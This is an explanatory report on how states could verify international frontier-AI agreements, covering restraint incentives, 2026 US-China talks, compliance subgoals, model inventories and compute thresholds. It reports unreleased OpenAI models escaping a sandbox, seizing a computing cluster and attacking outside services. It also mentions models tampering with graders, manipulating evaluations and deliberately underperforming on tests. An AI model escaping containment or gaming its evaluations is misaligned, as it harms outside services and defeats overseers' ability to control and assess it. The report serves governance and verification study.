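# Verifying international AI agreements: confirming which frontier systems exist and what tests and mitigations were applied

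## Why states would want to check each other's frontier AI

Verifying an international AI agreement means confirming that states are keeping their promises to limit or safeguard their most capable AI systems. As of December 2026, no international agreement provides for this. Researchers' knowledge of it comes from proposals, pilots, national laws, satellite searches for data centres and the much older practice of arms control. The subject reached diplomacy during 2026, as heads of AI companies began to ask for slower development and the United States and China opened talks on the risks.

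Frontier systems are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability, together with the software and safeguards through which people use them. American and Chinese companies make the most powerful ones. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that China is generally seen as slightly behind.

### How a frontier system comes about

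Tarn, a company invented for this example, wants a model that writes software and carries out research with little supervision. It begins by filling a data centre with 40,000 recent AI chips. Because chips differ in speed, people compare data centres by converting their capacity into H100-equivalents, named after the H100 chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. If each of Tarn's chips does the work of two and a half H100s, the data centre has a capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

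Next comes the training run. The chips work through an enormous body of text and other data, predict what comes next, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that later predictions come out slightly better. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ of these a second, and in a real run it might manage 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, Tarn's run comes to

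100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Half as many chips would perform the same total computation in 200 days. A limit written in FLOP therefore covers developers whether they use a large cluster briefly or a small one for longer, although the small cluster is easier to overlook.

Training produces a file of numbers called weights. If Tarn's model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, the file is two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did.

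A newly trained model continues text well but is unreliable at most other things. Tarn trains it further, on examples of good answers and on tasks that a program can mark, until it follows instructions and works through long jobs. Tarn then runs evaluations, which test what a system can do or tends to do. One might test whether the model can guide a novice through a difficult virology protocol, and another whether it tries to tamper with the program that marks its work. If the results are worrying, Tarn adds mitigations, which are measures that lower a system's risk. These can apply to training (teaching the model to refuse certain requests), deployment (a filter that blocks dangerous answers) or the organisation (rules about which employees may copy the weights).

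Release is the last step. Tarn's own staff, and AI agents working on its next model, may use the model for weeks or months before then. Much of the danger can arise in this period. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal sandbox (a closed-off test environment) in July 2026, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. A foreign government that examined only released products would have had no reason to look at those models. When Tarn releases its model, it can offer access through a website and keep the weights private, or it can publish the weights, after which nobody can recall the copies.

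### What verification is

Suppose Tarn's government has promised a rival state that no company in Tarn will carry out a training run above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The rival photographs Tarn's data centre from orbit every week and estimates from the cooling equipment how many chips are inside. This is monitoring, which means collecting information about what another party does.

Verification goes a step further by comparing the information with a particular promise and judging whether the party has kept it. At the rate worked out above, Tarn's chips perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so they would need about 145 days on a single run to break the limit. The photographs may show that the chips were running for 145 days, but not whether they were used for one large run or for answering customers' questions. The rival also has to consider whether Tarn has a second, unphotographed data centre, since a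 party can break a promise through an omission as well as a false statement.

Enforcement is the response to a finding of cheating, from a diplomatic complaint to sanctions or resuming the AI race. Trust means relying on a promise without checking it. Verification reduces the trust an agreement needs but cannot eliminate it, because the state doing the checking must still rely on its own instruments and on some facts it cannot observe.

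### The argument from mutual restraint

States would want to check each other's frontier AI because each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other is holding back too. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) describes the problem for both countries. If American laboratories slow down while China continues at full speed, the United States may give up its advantage in a technology that could matter more than any other this century. If China restrains its developers while believing that American laboratories are secretly pressing on, it has every reason to defect.

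A toy calculation with invented values illustrates how confident a state must be that its rival is holding back before it does the same. Suppose each state values mutual restraint at 4, a race between both at 2, racing while the other holds back at 3, and holding back alone at 0. If a state puts the probability that its rival is holding back at *p*, then holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice when *p* is above two thirds. Both states may prefer mutual restraint and still race, because neither can be that confident about the other.

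These values favour the argument, since many people in both governments would rate a secret lead above mutual restraint, perhaps at 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds the 4*p* from restraint at every probability, so no amount of confidence in the rival's good behaviour makes restraint the better choice. The prospect of discovery still can. Suppose that a cheat gets 5 if undetected, but that on detection the rival resumes racing and both end up with 2. If the probability of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 5 − 3*d*, which is less than the value of mutual restraint once *d* passes one third. Wagman, who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, likewise argues that perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly".

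This calculation works only if cheating is discovered before the cheat has gained something its rival cannot undo. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its successors. If so, a check that takes a year to expose a hidden project could be worth little, and the speed of detection matters as much as its probability.

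What the parties agree to restrain also matters. Wagman would have them agree on warning signs at which specified development steps slow or pause, rather than on a permanent speed limit. Her candidates include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI performs by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate evaluations, and unusual jumps in computing use. A rival state might detect a jump in computing use from outside, but the other two signs occur inside a company's systems, and a state could learn of them only through access, informants or the other side's word.

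### Measures that pay off regardless

One objection is that this argument exaggerates how much safety depends on rivals. A company whose models attack its own computing cluster has enough reason to fix them, whatever China does. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered pathogens protect a country from criminals as well as from foreign AI, and a laboratory that guards its model weights against theft also protects its lead. IFP bases its policy list on this idea and recommends steps that bring benefits even if the feared risks never materialise and that do not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has committed the company to one such step without waiting for competitors.

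The objection is right about those measures, but they are on the list because they slow development only a little. Leaving 100,000 H100-equivalents idle for three months, or keeping a strong model from helping design the next one, would slow it a great deal. These are the steps people mean when they talk about slowing down, and the worry about rivals applies fully to them.

A state with a comfortable lead can instead use part of it to be cautious. If it is nine months ahead, it can pause for three months and still be six months ahead. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues for keeping democracies ahead and treats their advantage in computing capacity as the main asset, and IFP wants tighter chip controls partly to give the United States more time to manage the risks. But to rely on its lead, Washington has to know how large it is, which requires good information about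 Chinese laboratories even with no treaty in force. Relying on a lead also offers Beijing nothing in return for restraint of its own. George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that China regards the American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem in the competition. Mutual verification looks most useful where restraint means giving up a lot and the gap between the parties is small or uncertain.

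### Where things stand in December 2026

The most direct call for restraint came in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP identifies three claims behind the letter: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. IFP judges that the first has empirical support, while the other two rest more on qualitative argument. The letter doesn't include a verification scheme, but IFP proposes some ways to develop one, including a consortium of government and industry to build verification technology and a data centre designed from the start so that outsiders can verify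 what happens in it.

Amodei's essay followed in September with a three-step plan. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key to making any such commitment verifiable, and they are the part of the plan that Anthropic has promised to carry out alone. The essay calls for global coordination only "to the extent this is possible" and warns that compliance would be hard to verify. Wagman points out that even if evaluators inside a company could vouch for that laboratory, Washington would still not know whether Beijing was complying.

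The United States and China now have a channel for discussing AI, but very little else. They held earlier talks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement.

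On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the proposal did not include chip export controls. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the first session of the dialogue as part of the trade consultations. Within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House described a channel for "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term, while the Chinese version said "AI incidents".

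A notification channel is useful in a crisis, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University pointed out to Lim and Kok that it requires only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities, not prior strategic trust. Such lines have a patchy record. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Notification also doesn't provide verification, because the sender decides what to report. Silence may mean that nothing happened or that the sender chose not to report it. Two months after the proposal, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

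The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before the November round, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could one day help verification, since two states that test in the same way can compare results, but neither would be checking the other's results. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, a term that does not specify any measure that could be inspected.

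Bessent's own account was narrower. He described an understanding that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has an obvious way to confirm this from outside the other's chain of command. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump spoke against global AI rules on the day of the meeting, while Xi urged safety coordination. Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

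Even with more political will, it is unclear who would do the checking. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both Washington and Beijing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience within the US government of testing frontier models, but it has no power over their release and works through voluntary arrangements with the companies. An executive order of June 2026 encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. China has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks. For now, if China asked to see how an American model performed in its tests, it would be requesting results that the US government itself obtains only when the company agrees.

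## From a treaty promise to claims that can be checked

Suppose the two governments get past these obstacles, and each promises that none of its companies will deploy a frontier model widely until it has tested the model's risks and reduced them to a manageable level. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same promise as its example. No inspector could check this promise as written, because it leaves open which models count as frontier, how much use makes a deployment wide, and who decides that a risk is manageable.

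The solution is to restate the promise as a rule about things an inspector can measure. Baker and colleagues write such rules in terms of models, code and data, including user inputs and model outputs. For example, a duty to test becomes a requirement to evaluate the model each time its training has used a set number of additional FLOP, and a duty to block dangerous requests becomes a condition on which inputs reach the model and which outputs leave it. The rule for Tarn, the invented company from the last section, might cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Before using more than 2,000 H100-equivalents to run such a model, a company would have to give it an agreed virology test, and the model would have to get fewer than a fifth of the questions right with its filters switched on.

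A rival could buy access to Tarn's product and try the questions itself, but that would not show whether Tarn has kept the rule. It would miss unreleased models, such as one Tarn runs for a ministry that wants it for cyberattacks. Tarn might also recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them a safer model than everyone else gets. So the rival needs information from inside Tarn and a way to check whether it is reliable.

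### Four claims that add up to compliance

Researchers call the party that has to show its compliance the Prover, and they call the party that checks this compliance the Verifier. In a treaty between two states, each state plays both roles. The Prover begins with a declaration, a formal statement of the facts the treaty covers. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, companies declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they used them for, including the model weights, training data and code. Special technology would let the Verifier test this material without seeing it.

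A declaration must be both correct and complete. It is correct if everything the Prover declared is true, and complete if the Prover declared everything it had to. Suppose Tarn has two data centres. If it accurately describes only one, its declaration is correct but incomplete. If it lists both but reports its training run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as 9 × 10²⁵ to stay under the threshold, its declaration is complete but incorrect.

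Baker and colleagues split compliance into four claims, which they call subgoals. They adapted the split from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

- 1.A: Declared work took place as stated. Tarn trained the model it presents, with the data and code it describes, and that model produced the answers Tarn attributes to it.
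- 1.B: Declared work has the required properties. Tarn's model passes the virology test with its filters on. This needs a separate check because an honest declaration can describe a breach: Tarn might openly declare a model that never took the test and hope that nobody notices.
- 2.A: Known data centres did no large undeclared work. Tarn did not train a second model in the building the Verifier already knows about.
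- 2.B: No large undeclared clusters exist. This covers chips scattered over many sites if one organisation controls them.

"Large" here means an amount of computing that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. The scheme does not cover smaller uses, partly because checking them would mean intruding on ordinary computers.

The four claims together imply compliance because they cover every large use of AI chips by the Prover. If the Prover declared the use, 1.A guarantees that the description is true and 1.B guarantees that the work described obeys the rules. If the Prover did not declare it, the work must have run either on a cluster the Verifier knows about, which 2.A rules out, or on one it doesn't know about, which 2.B rules out.

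In practice the Verifier will be only fairly sure of each claim, and the doubts accumulate. If it is 90% sure of 1.A, and 90% sure of each further claim given the ones before, it can be only about 66% sure (0.9⁴) that all four hold. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, it would need to be more than 97% sure of each claim.

The proof also has a gap because a large training run can be split into parts that are not themselves "large". Suppose Tarn secretly does 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in its known data centre, copies the half-trained model onto a portable drive, and does another 6 × 10²⁵ on an undeclared cluster. Tarn then has an undeclared model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the threshold of 10²⁶. But each half is below the threshold, so a Verifier who looks only for undeclared work above it will correctly report none in either place.

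Baker and colleagues propose a buffer, which means searching each hiding place for violations smaller than the one that matters. If the Verifier can show that neither place holds as much as 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared training, the two cannot add up to the threshold of 10²⁶. Tarn could also hide training by misdescribing declared work, which would be a third hiding place and would lower the limit for each to a third of the threshold. Lower limits are harder to verify because many checks rely on random samples and approximate measurements, and smaller violations are harder to tell from noise.

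### The trouble with "there are no others"

Tarn can prove that it has a data centre by letting inspectors in, but it has no comparable way to prove that it doesn't have another one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it lacks the capability may take a great deal of evidence. It can explain convincingly what one research team does and still have no good way to show that no other team exists. It can also publish its laws, and even its prosecutions, without showing that no secret order overrides them.

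The more likely a search is to find a secret cluster, the stronger the evidence when it finds nothing. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that Tarn has a secret cluster, and it searches with a method that would find such a cluster 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a secret cluster falls only to about 15%, because the method would usually miss one. With a method that works 90% of the time, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 2%.

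How much doubt to accept is a political decision. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number was a judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection.

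Harack and colleagues describe three ways inspectors cope. First, inspectors build the process around declarations, because these are limited in number and contain definite claims about the world. Second, they look for omissions and inconsistencies, which also discourages cheating. Third, they rely on computing power being finite. If a country has a million H100-equivalents and inspectors know what 950,000 of them are used for, no secret project there can have more than 50,000. This last method fails if the country makes chips in secret. Outsiders could still roughly estimate that hidden production, because money and engineers committed to the country's known factories are not available for secret ones.

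"This model cannot guide a novice through a virology protocol" is a negative claim, like the claim that no undeclared clusters exist, and it belongs under 1.B. A model that passes a dangerous test question has shown that it can answer it, but a failure shows only that these testers did not get a correct answer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that many properties of frontier models are difficult to verify directly, even for the companies that made them.

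### The weakest link

To illustrate with invented detection rates for the four claims, suppose the Verifier has a 95% chance of catching Tarn if it misdescribes declared work, 90% if it declares a model that fails the test, 90% if it runs undeclared work in a known data centre, and 30% if it builds a secret cluster. The average of 76% overstates how well the regime works, because a state that has decided to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. Tarn would build the secret cluster, and the regime would have only a 30% chance of catching it.

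The Verifier therefore gains nothing by improving the 95% to 99%, but raising the 30% to 60% would double the chance of catching a rational cheat. One way to do this is to check the same claim with several independent methods. Three methods that each find a secret cluster 30% of the time would together find it 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of the time, though less often if they tend to miss the same clusters. Baker and colleagues recommend this redundancy for every subgoal, with sources as different as chip features, devices attached to the chips, and whistleblowers.

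The route with the lowest chance of detection also matters for deterrence. In the last section's toy calculation, cheating was worth less than mutual restraint once the chance of detection passed one third. The average of 76% is well above that threshold, but cheating by the 30% route is worth 5 − 3 × 0.3 = 4.1, slightly more than the 4 from mutual restraint.

This reasoning depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. One is that all routes are equally easy, when a secret cluster needs chips, power, a building and people who keep quiet. If that extra effort lowers the evader's payoff by 0.2, to 3.9, restraint becomes the better choice even though the chance of detection is the same. Another assumption is that the evader knows the odds of detection accurately. A government that suspects an informant among its own engineers may think its risk is much higher than 30%. The reasoning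 also assumes that the evader is a single calculating actor, but a company that breaks the rules without its government's knowledge may use whatever route is available.

Another assumption is that the evader uses only one route. If that is wrong, the real chance of detection can be lower than estimated. Suppose Tarn splits its violation, and the half in the known data centre has a 10% chance of discovery and the half in a small secret cluster 15%. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one half is discovered is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%, which is below the supposed minimum of 30%. With chances of 50% and 20% instead, splitting would raise the total to 60%. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that combining small violations can either raise or lower the risk of detection. The weakest link is a good guide to where a regime needs work, but it does not guarantee a minimum chance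 of detection.

### Other ways to divide the problem

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the chips instead of the declarations. Its principle is that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. This leads to three sub-problems: preventing monitored facilities from breaking the rules, making sure that newly made chips end up in monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that are hidden. The first roughly corresponds to 1.A, 1.B and 2.A, and the other two divide 2.B into separate problems.

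That split is useful because it takes time into account. If every new chip goes straight from the factory into a monitored building, inspectors need to search only for hidden chips that existed when the agreement began. But the split groups together very different questions about declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten accept a complete shutdown as the last resort for a facility that inspectors cannot vouch for. A shutdown stops a violation, but it would not show Tarn's rival whether the virology test was genuine. They also assume that each country carries out its own enforcement properly, and do not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. For states that want to confirm tests and mitigations, the four subgoals are the better fit.

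Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they concentrate on controlling known facilities and give less attention to chips that escape tracking or are already hidden. They argue that as dangerous models come to need less computing, the search for hidden capacity will fail first, because a building that houses a small cluster looks much like any other commercial building. They do not say that research should concentrate on this problem, since progress may be harder to make there. The oldest of the eight proposals, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), left the question of how states should respond to a violation for future work, and both newer frameworks also leave it open.

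Engineers can use the subgoals to define what a given device would do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which covers the data entering and leaving AI clusters, addresses only subgoals 1.A and 2.A. Even a flawless version of the device would not help with a cluster that nobody had attached it to.

Verification approaches can also be sorted by method. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims" and distinguishes three approaches to verifying them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The paper, written by Chinese and Western researchers and released through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, treats the approaches as complementary and their mechanisms as unequally mature. A year earlier, the UN Scientific Advisory Board drew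 up a comparable list that included audits by people, software that keeps hard-to-falsify records, hardware that provides evidence of what a developer did, and protection for whistleblowers.

Lists of methods and lists of claims are most useful together, because a method that works well for one claim can be useless for another. An auditor inside Tarn can watch the virology test, and a cryptographic record can help show that the declared training produced the model the auditor sees. Neither helps much with a secret cluster, where nobody will let the auditor in and there is no record to examine. A regime could therefore have all three approaches that Shih and colleagues name and still be weak on 2.B.

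Some agreements need fewer than four claims. If Tarn's government wants to show only that one particular model passed its test, 1.A and 1.B are enough. Daley considers a different bargain, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a threshold in advance and let each other monitor it, without capping what either may build. Each would get warning of what the other was about to train. Nobody would have to evaluate the finished model, so most of 1.B would be unnecessary, including some of the most intrusive checks. The two negative claims, which are the hardest part, would still be needed, because a warning system is of little use if the most important runs are never declared.

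### When the rule holds and the danger remains

The promise could fail in its purpose even if all four claims were true. The Verifier can confirm that Tarn's model got fewer than a fifth of the virology questions right. Biologists and test designers have to judge whether a fifth is the right limit and whether the questions measure how much the model would help a would-be poisoner, because better inspection won't answer either question. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rules as a separate unsolved problem. Where nobody can write a rule that precisely targets the harmful cases, they suggest cautious thresholds and regular reviews.

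Reviews are necessary because thresholds go out of date. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years. That is well below Tarn's threshold, so a company could build and release the model untested while meeting every declaration requirement. Lowering the threshold would cover the model again, but it would also cover many more developers, and clusters small enough to be hard to find. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can work permanently. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models, so that others understand new capabilities and can prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

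Another gap in the promise is that it covers only wide deployment, and a frontier model may do harm without being widely deployed. OpenAI had not released the models behind the July 2026 breakout, so a company in the same position could have kept such a promise. To cover these cases, testing would have to happen before a company's own staff start using a model in their work.

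## What an inventory of frontier systems would list

A requirement to test every frontier model before anyone uses it depends on a list of those models and a rule for what counts as a frontier model. Models are harder to count than missiles because developers constantly alter, copy and combine them.

### What to count

Suppose Tarn saved its model's weights every four hours during the 100-day training run, in case of a crash. It now has 600 saved versions, called checkpoints, the last of which is the finished base model. Tarn makes three variants of this base model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. One variant is an assistant for the public, one is for a ministry, and one is used only by Tarn's own researchers. Tarn also makes a compressed copy of each variant, with one byte per weight instead of two, to save on chips. It trains a small, cheap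 model from scratch with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the public product, a program called a router sends easy questions to the small model and hard ones to the assistant.

The number of frontier systems Tarn has depends on what the inventory counts. Tarn has one if the inventory counts training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, two if it counts products (one for the public and one for the ministry), and 607 if it counts sets of weights (600 + 3 + 3 + 1).

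An inventory of products would cover what users interact with, including the filters, but it would omit the researchers' version and list the public product's two models under one name. If the router sends 80 of the 100 questions in a virology test to the small model, the test provides little information about the large one.

A capability score comes closest to measuring what the parties care about, and it could identify a model that became dangerous with little computing power. But using the score to decide which models to list is circular, because the list is supposed to tell inspectors which models need testing, and a model has no score until someone tests it. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test.

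Training computation avoids both problems. A developer can estimate it before the run starts, and a model cannot lower it by deliberately doing badly on tests. Its weakness is that one run can lead to many models, some much more dangerous than others. The ministry's version might answer questions that the public assistant refuses. It is also unclear when a run ends, since developers often go back to an old model and train it further. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* deals with this by adding the original run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, so each set of weights is counted with all the computation that went into it. If Tarn spent 0.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on turning the base into the assistant, the assistant's total is 3.9 × 10²⁶. If only the later training counted, the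 total would be 4 × 10²⁵ and the assistant would not be listed.

Weights are the most exact unit for an inventory to list, since every test and every copy involves one particular file. But listing every file would make the inventory very long, and most entries would be useless early checkpoints.

A workable inventory could combine these units by using computation to select which families of models to list, giving each set of weights in use its own entry, and recording products as uses of an entry. A checkpoint would need an entry only once Tarn used it for something other than continuing the run, or copied it out of the training cluster. Tarn would then have eight entries: the base, the three variants, their three compressed copies, and the small model, included because it shares a product with a listed model. A single bulk record would cover the other 599 checkpoints.

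Existing rules are looser about versions. The RAISE Act lets each large developer explain in its own safety framework when it considers a model "substantially modified" enough to require a new report. In Europe, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the original provider's later versions belong to the same model's lifecycle and never count as a new model. Either approach may be enough for a regulator who can phone the company. A rival state would have more reason to worry, because Tarn's model could pass a test in January and Tarn could be selling a very different one under the same entry by June.

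Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if it uses enough computing. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* puts the threshold at one third of the original training computation. If Tarn published its small model and another firm trained it for a further 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 30% of the original, that firm would stay below the threshold. With 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 35%, it would cross it. The rule determines who is responsible for a modified model, but a treaty inventory should list the model in both cases.

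### Fixing a model's identity with a hash

Tarn can tie an entry to one exact file by computing the file's cryptographic hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint. A widely used hash function, SHA-256, cuts the file into 64-byte blocks and keeps a running 256-bit value. It scrambles each block into that value in turn. The final value is the hash, usually written as 64 characters.

Tarn's two-terabyte file has about 31 billion blocks. Changing one weight changes the running value at that block, and every later step spreads the difference further, so about half the bits of the final hash change. The same happens with short texts. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

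Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to a set of weights. Tarn can therefore commit itself to a model without showing it. In March, it gives the rival the model's 64-character hash. In June, inspectors watch a machine they trust compute the hash of the file Tarn presents for testing. If the two hashes match, the file is identical to the one from March, and Tarn has not swapped in a less dangerous model.

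A match doesn't show how Tarn trained the model, whether it uses this file or another to answer customers' questions, or whether it has other files it never mentioned.

A mismatch shows even less, because compressing the assistant changes the whole file, and so the hash, but barely changes its answers. Tarn could also rearrange the model's internal units in a way that changes the file but not the model's behaviour. Inspectors can easily check a declared compressed copy by running the same compression program on the declared parent and comparing the results. Confirming that one model is a fine-tuned version of another takes more work, because it may mean repeating part of the training.

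The parties could also agree that, above a certain number of chips, only weights with a listed hash may run. Running unlisted weights would then be a breach, so an inspector who found them would not have to determine whether a change to the weights was trivial or dangerous. Enforcing this rule would require a way to check which weights the chips are using.

The New START arms control treaty of 2010 is a partial precedent. Under it, the United States and Russia gave each missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier and exchanged updated lists every six months. Unlike those identifiers, a model's hash is the same for every perfect copy, so an inventory of hashes counts models and has to record the copies separately.

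### A sample entry

Tarn's entry for its public assistant might look like this. All the values are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | SHA-256 hash 7c1e…a904; 2 terabytes; declared 4 May |
| Parent model | Base model, hash e05b…13d7 |
| Training computation | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP inherited, 0.4 × 10²⁶ added; total 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Location of copies | Up to 100 running in data centre A, on 3,200 H100-equivalents; one backup in a vault |
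| Uses | Hard questions in the public product; easy ones go to the small model, hash 51d2…8e6f |
| Tests | Agreed virology test, 11 May: 14% right with filters on, 58% with filters off |
| Mitigations | Training to refuse dangerous requests; filter version 3, with its own hash; two employees must approve any copying of the weights |
| Compressed copy | Hash b7a0…42cd |

Inspectors with access to the file can confirm the identifier in minutes or hours. They can also check whether the declared training computation is plausible, though they cannot determine it from the weights. By a common rule of thumb, a run's total FLOP is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For a trillion weights, 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies about 58 trillion tokens. Had Tarn declared 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same file, the implied total would be only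 15 trillion, and the rival could ask to check whether the training data was that small. The rule needs adjusting for models that use only some of their weights on each token.

The number of copies goes out of date fastest, because a company starts and stops them as demand changes. The entry therefore lists a maximum for each site. A hundred copies at 32 H100-equivalents each total 3,200, which also puts Tarn above the 2,000 at which its treaty requires the virology test. If Tarn's weights were published, this line could contain only a note that copies are public.

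Filters need a separate identifier because they are not part of the model's weights. If Tarn switched off its filter, the model's hash would stay the same, so a model sold with different safeguards would need a separate inventory entry for each version.

A rival would learn a lot from such an entry, including where the chips are and how the model behaves without its safeguards. The parties would probably share some parts of the entry openly and keep others sealed until an inspection.

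### Where laws and treaty proposals draw the line

Legislators have mostly used training computation to decide which models deserve attention. The EU's AI Act has two thresholds, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. The AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or make images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider can challenge this presumption, and the Commission can itself designate other models as posing systemic risk.

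California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ training operations. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Treaty proposals use the same measure for bans. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four specify numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the lowest. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring from 10²², and limit further training of existing models to 10²³. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, would prohibit them above 10²⁷ and require a licence from 10²⁵.

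The table applies these thresholds to three models. The smallest is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. For the treaty proposals, the table shows what would happen to a new training run of the same size.

| Rule | gpt-oss-120B, 5 × 10²⁴ | Tarn's small model, 4 × 10²⁵ | Tarn's assistant, 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose | Systemic risk presumed | Systemic risk presumed |
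| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Not covered | Not covered | Frontier model |
| Scher and colleagues | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | No licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The thresholds vary partly because they serve different aims. A law that requires paperwork can start low, but a ban on everything above 10²⁴ makes sense only if the goal is to stop the frontier from advancing. That is the goal of Scher and colleagues, who argue that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and that setting the threshold too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

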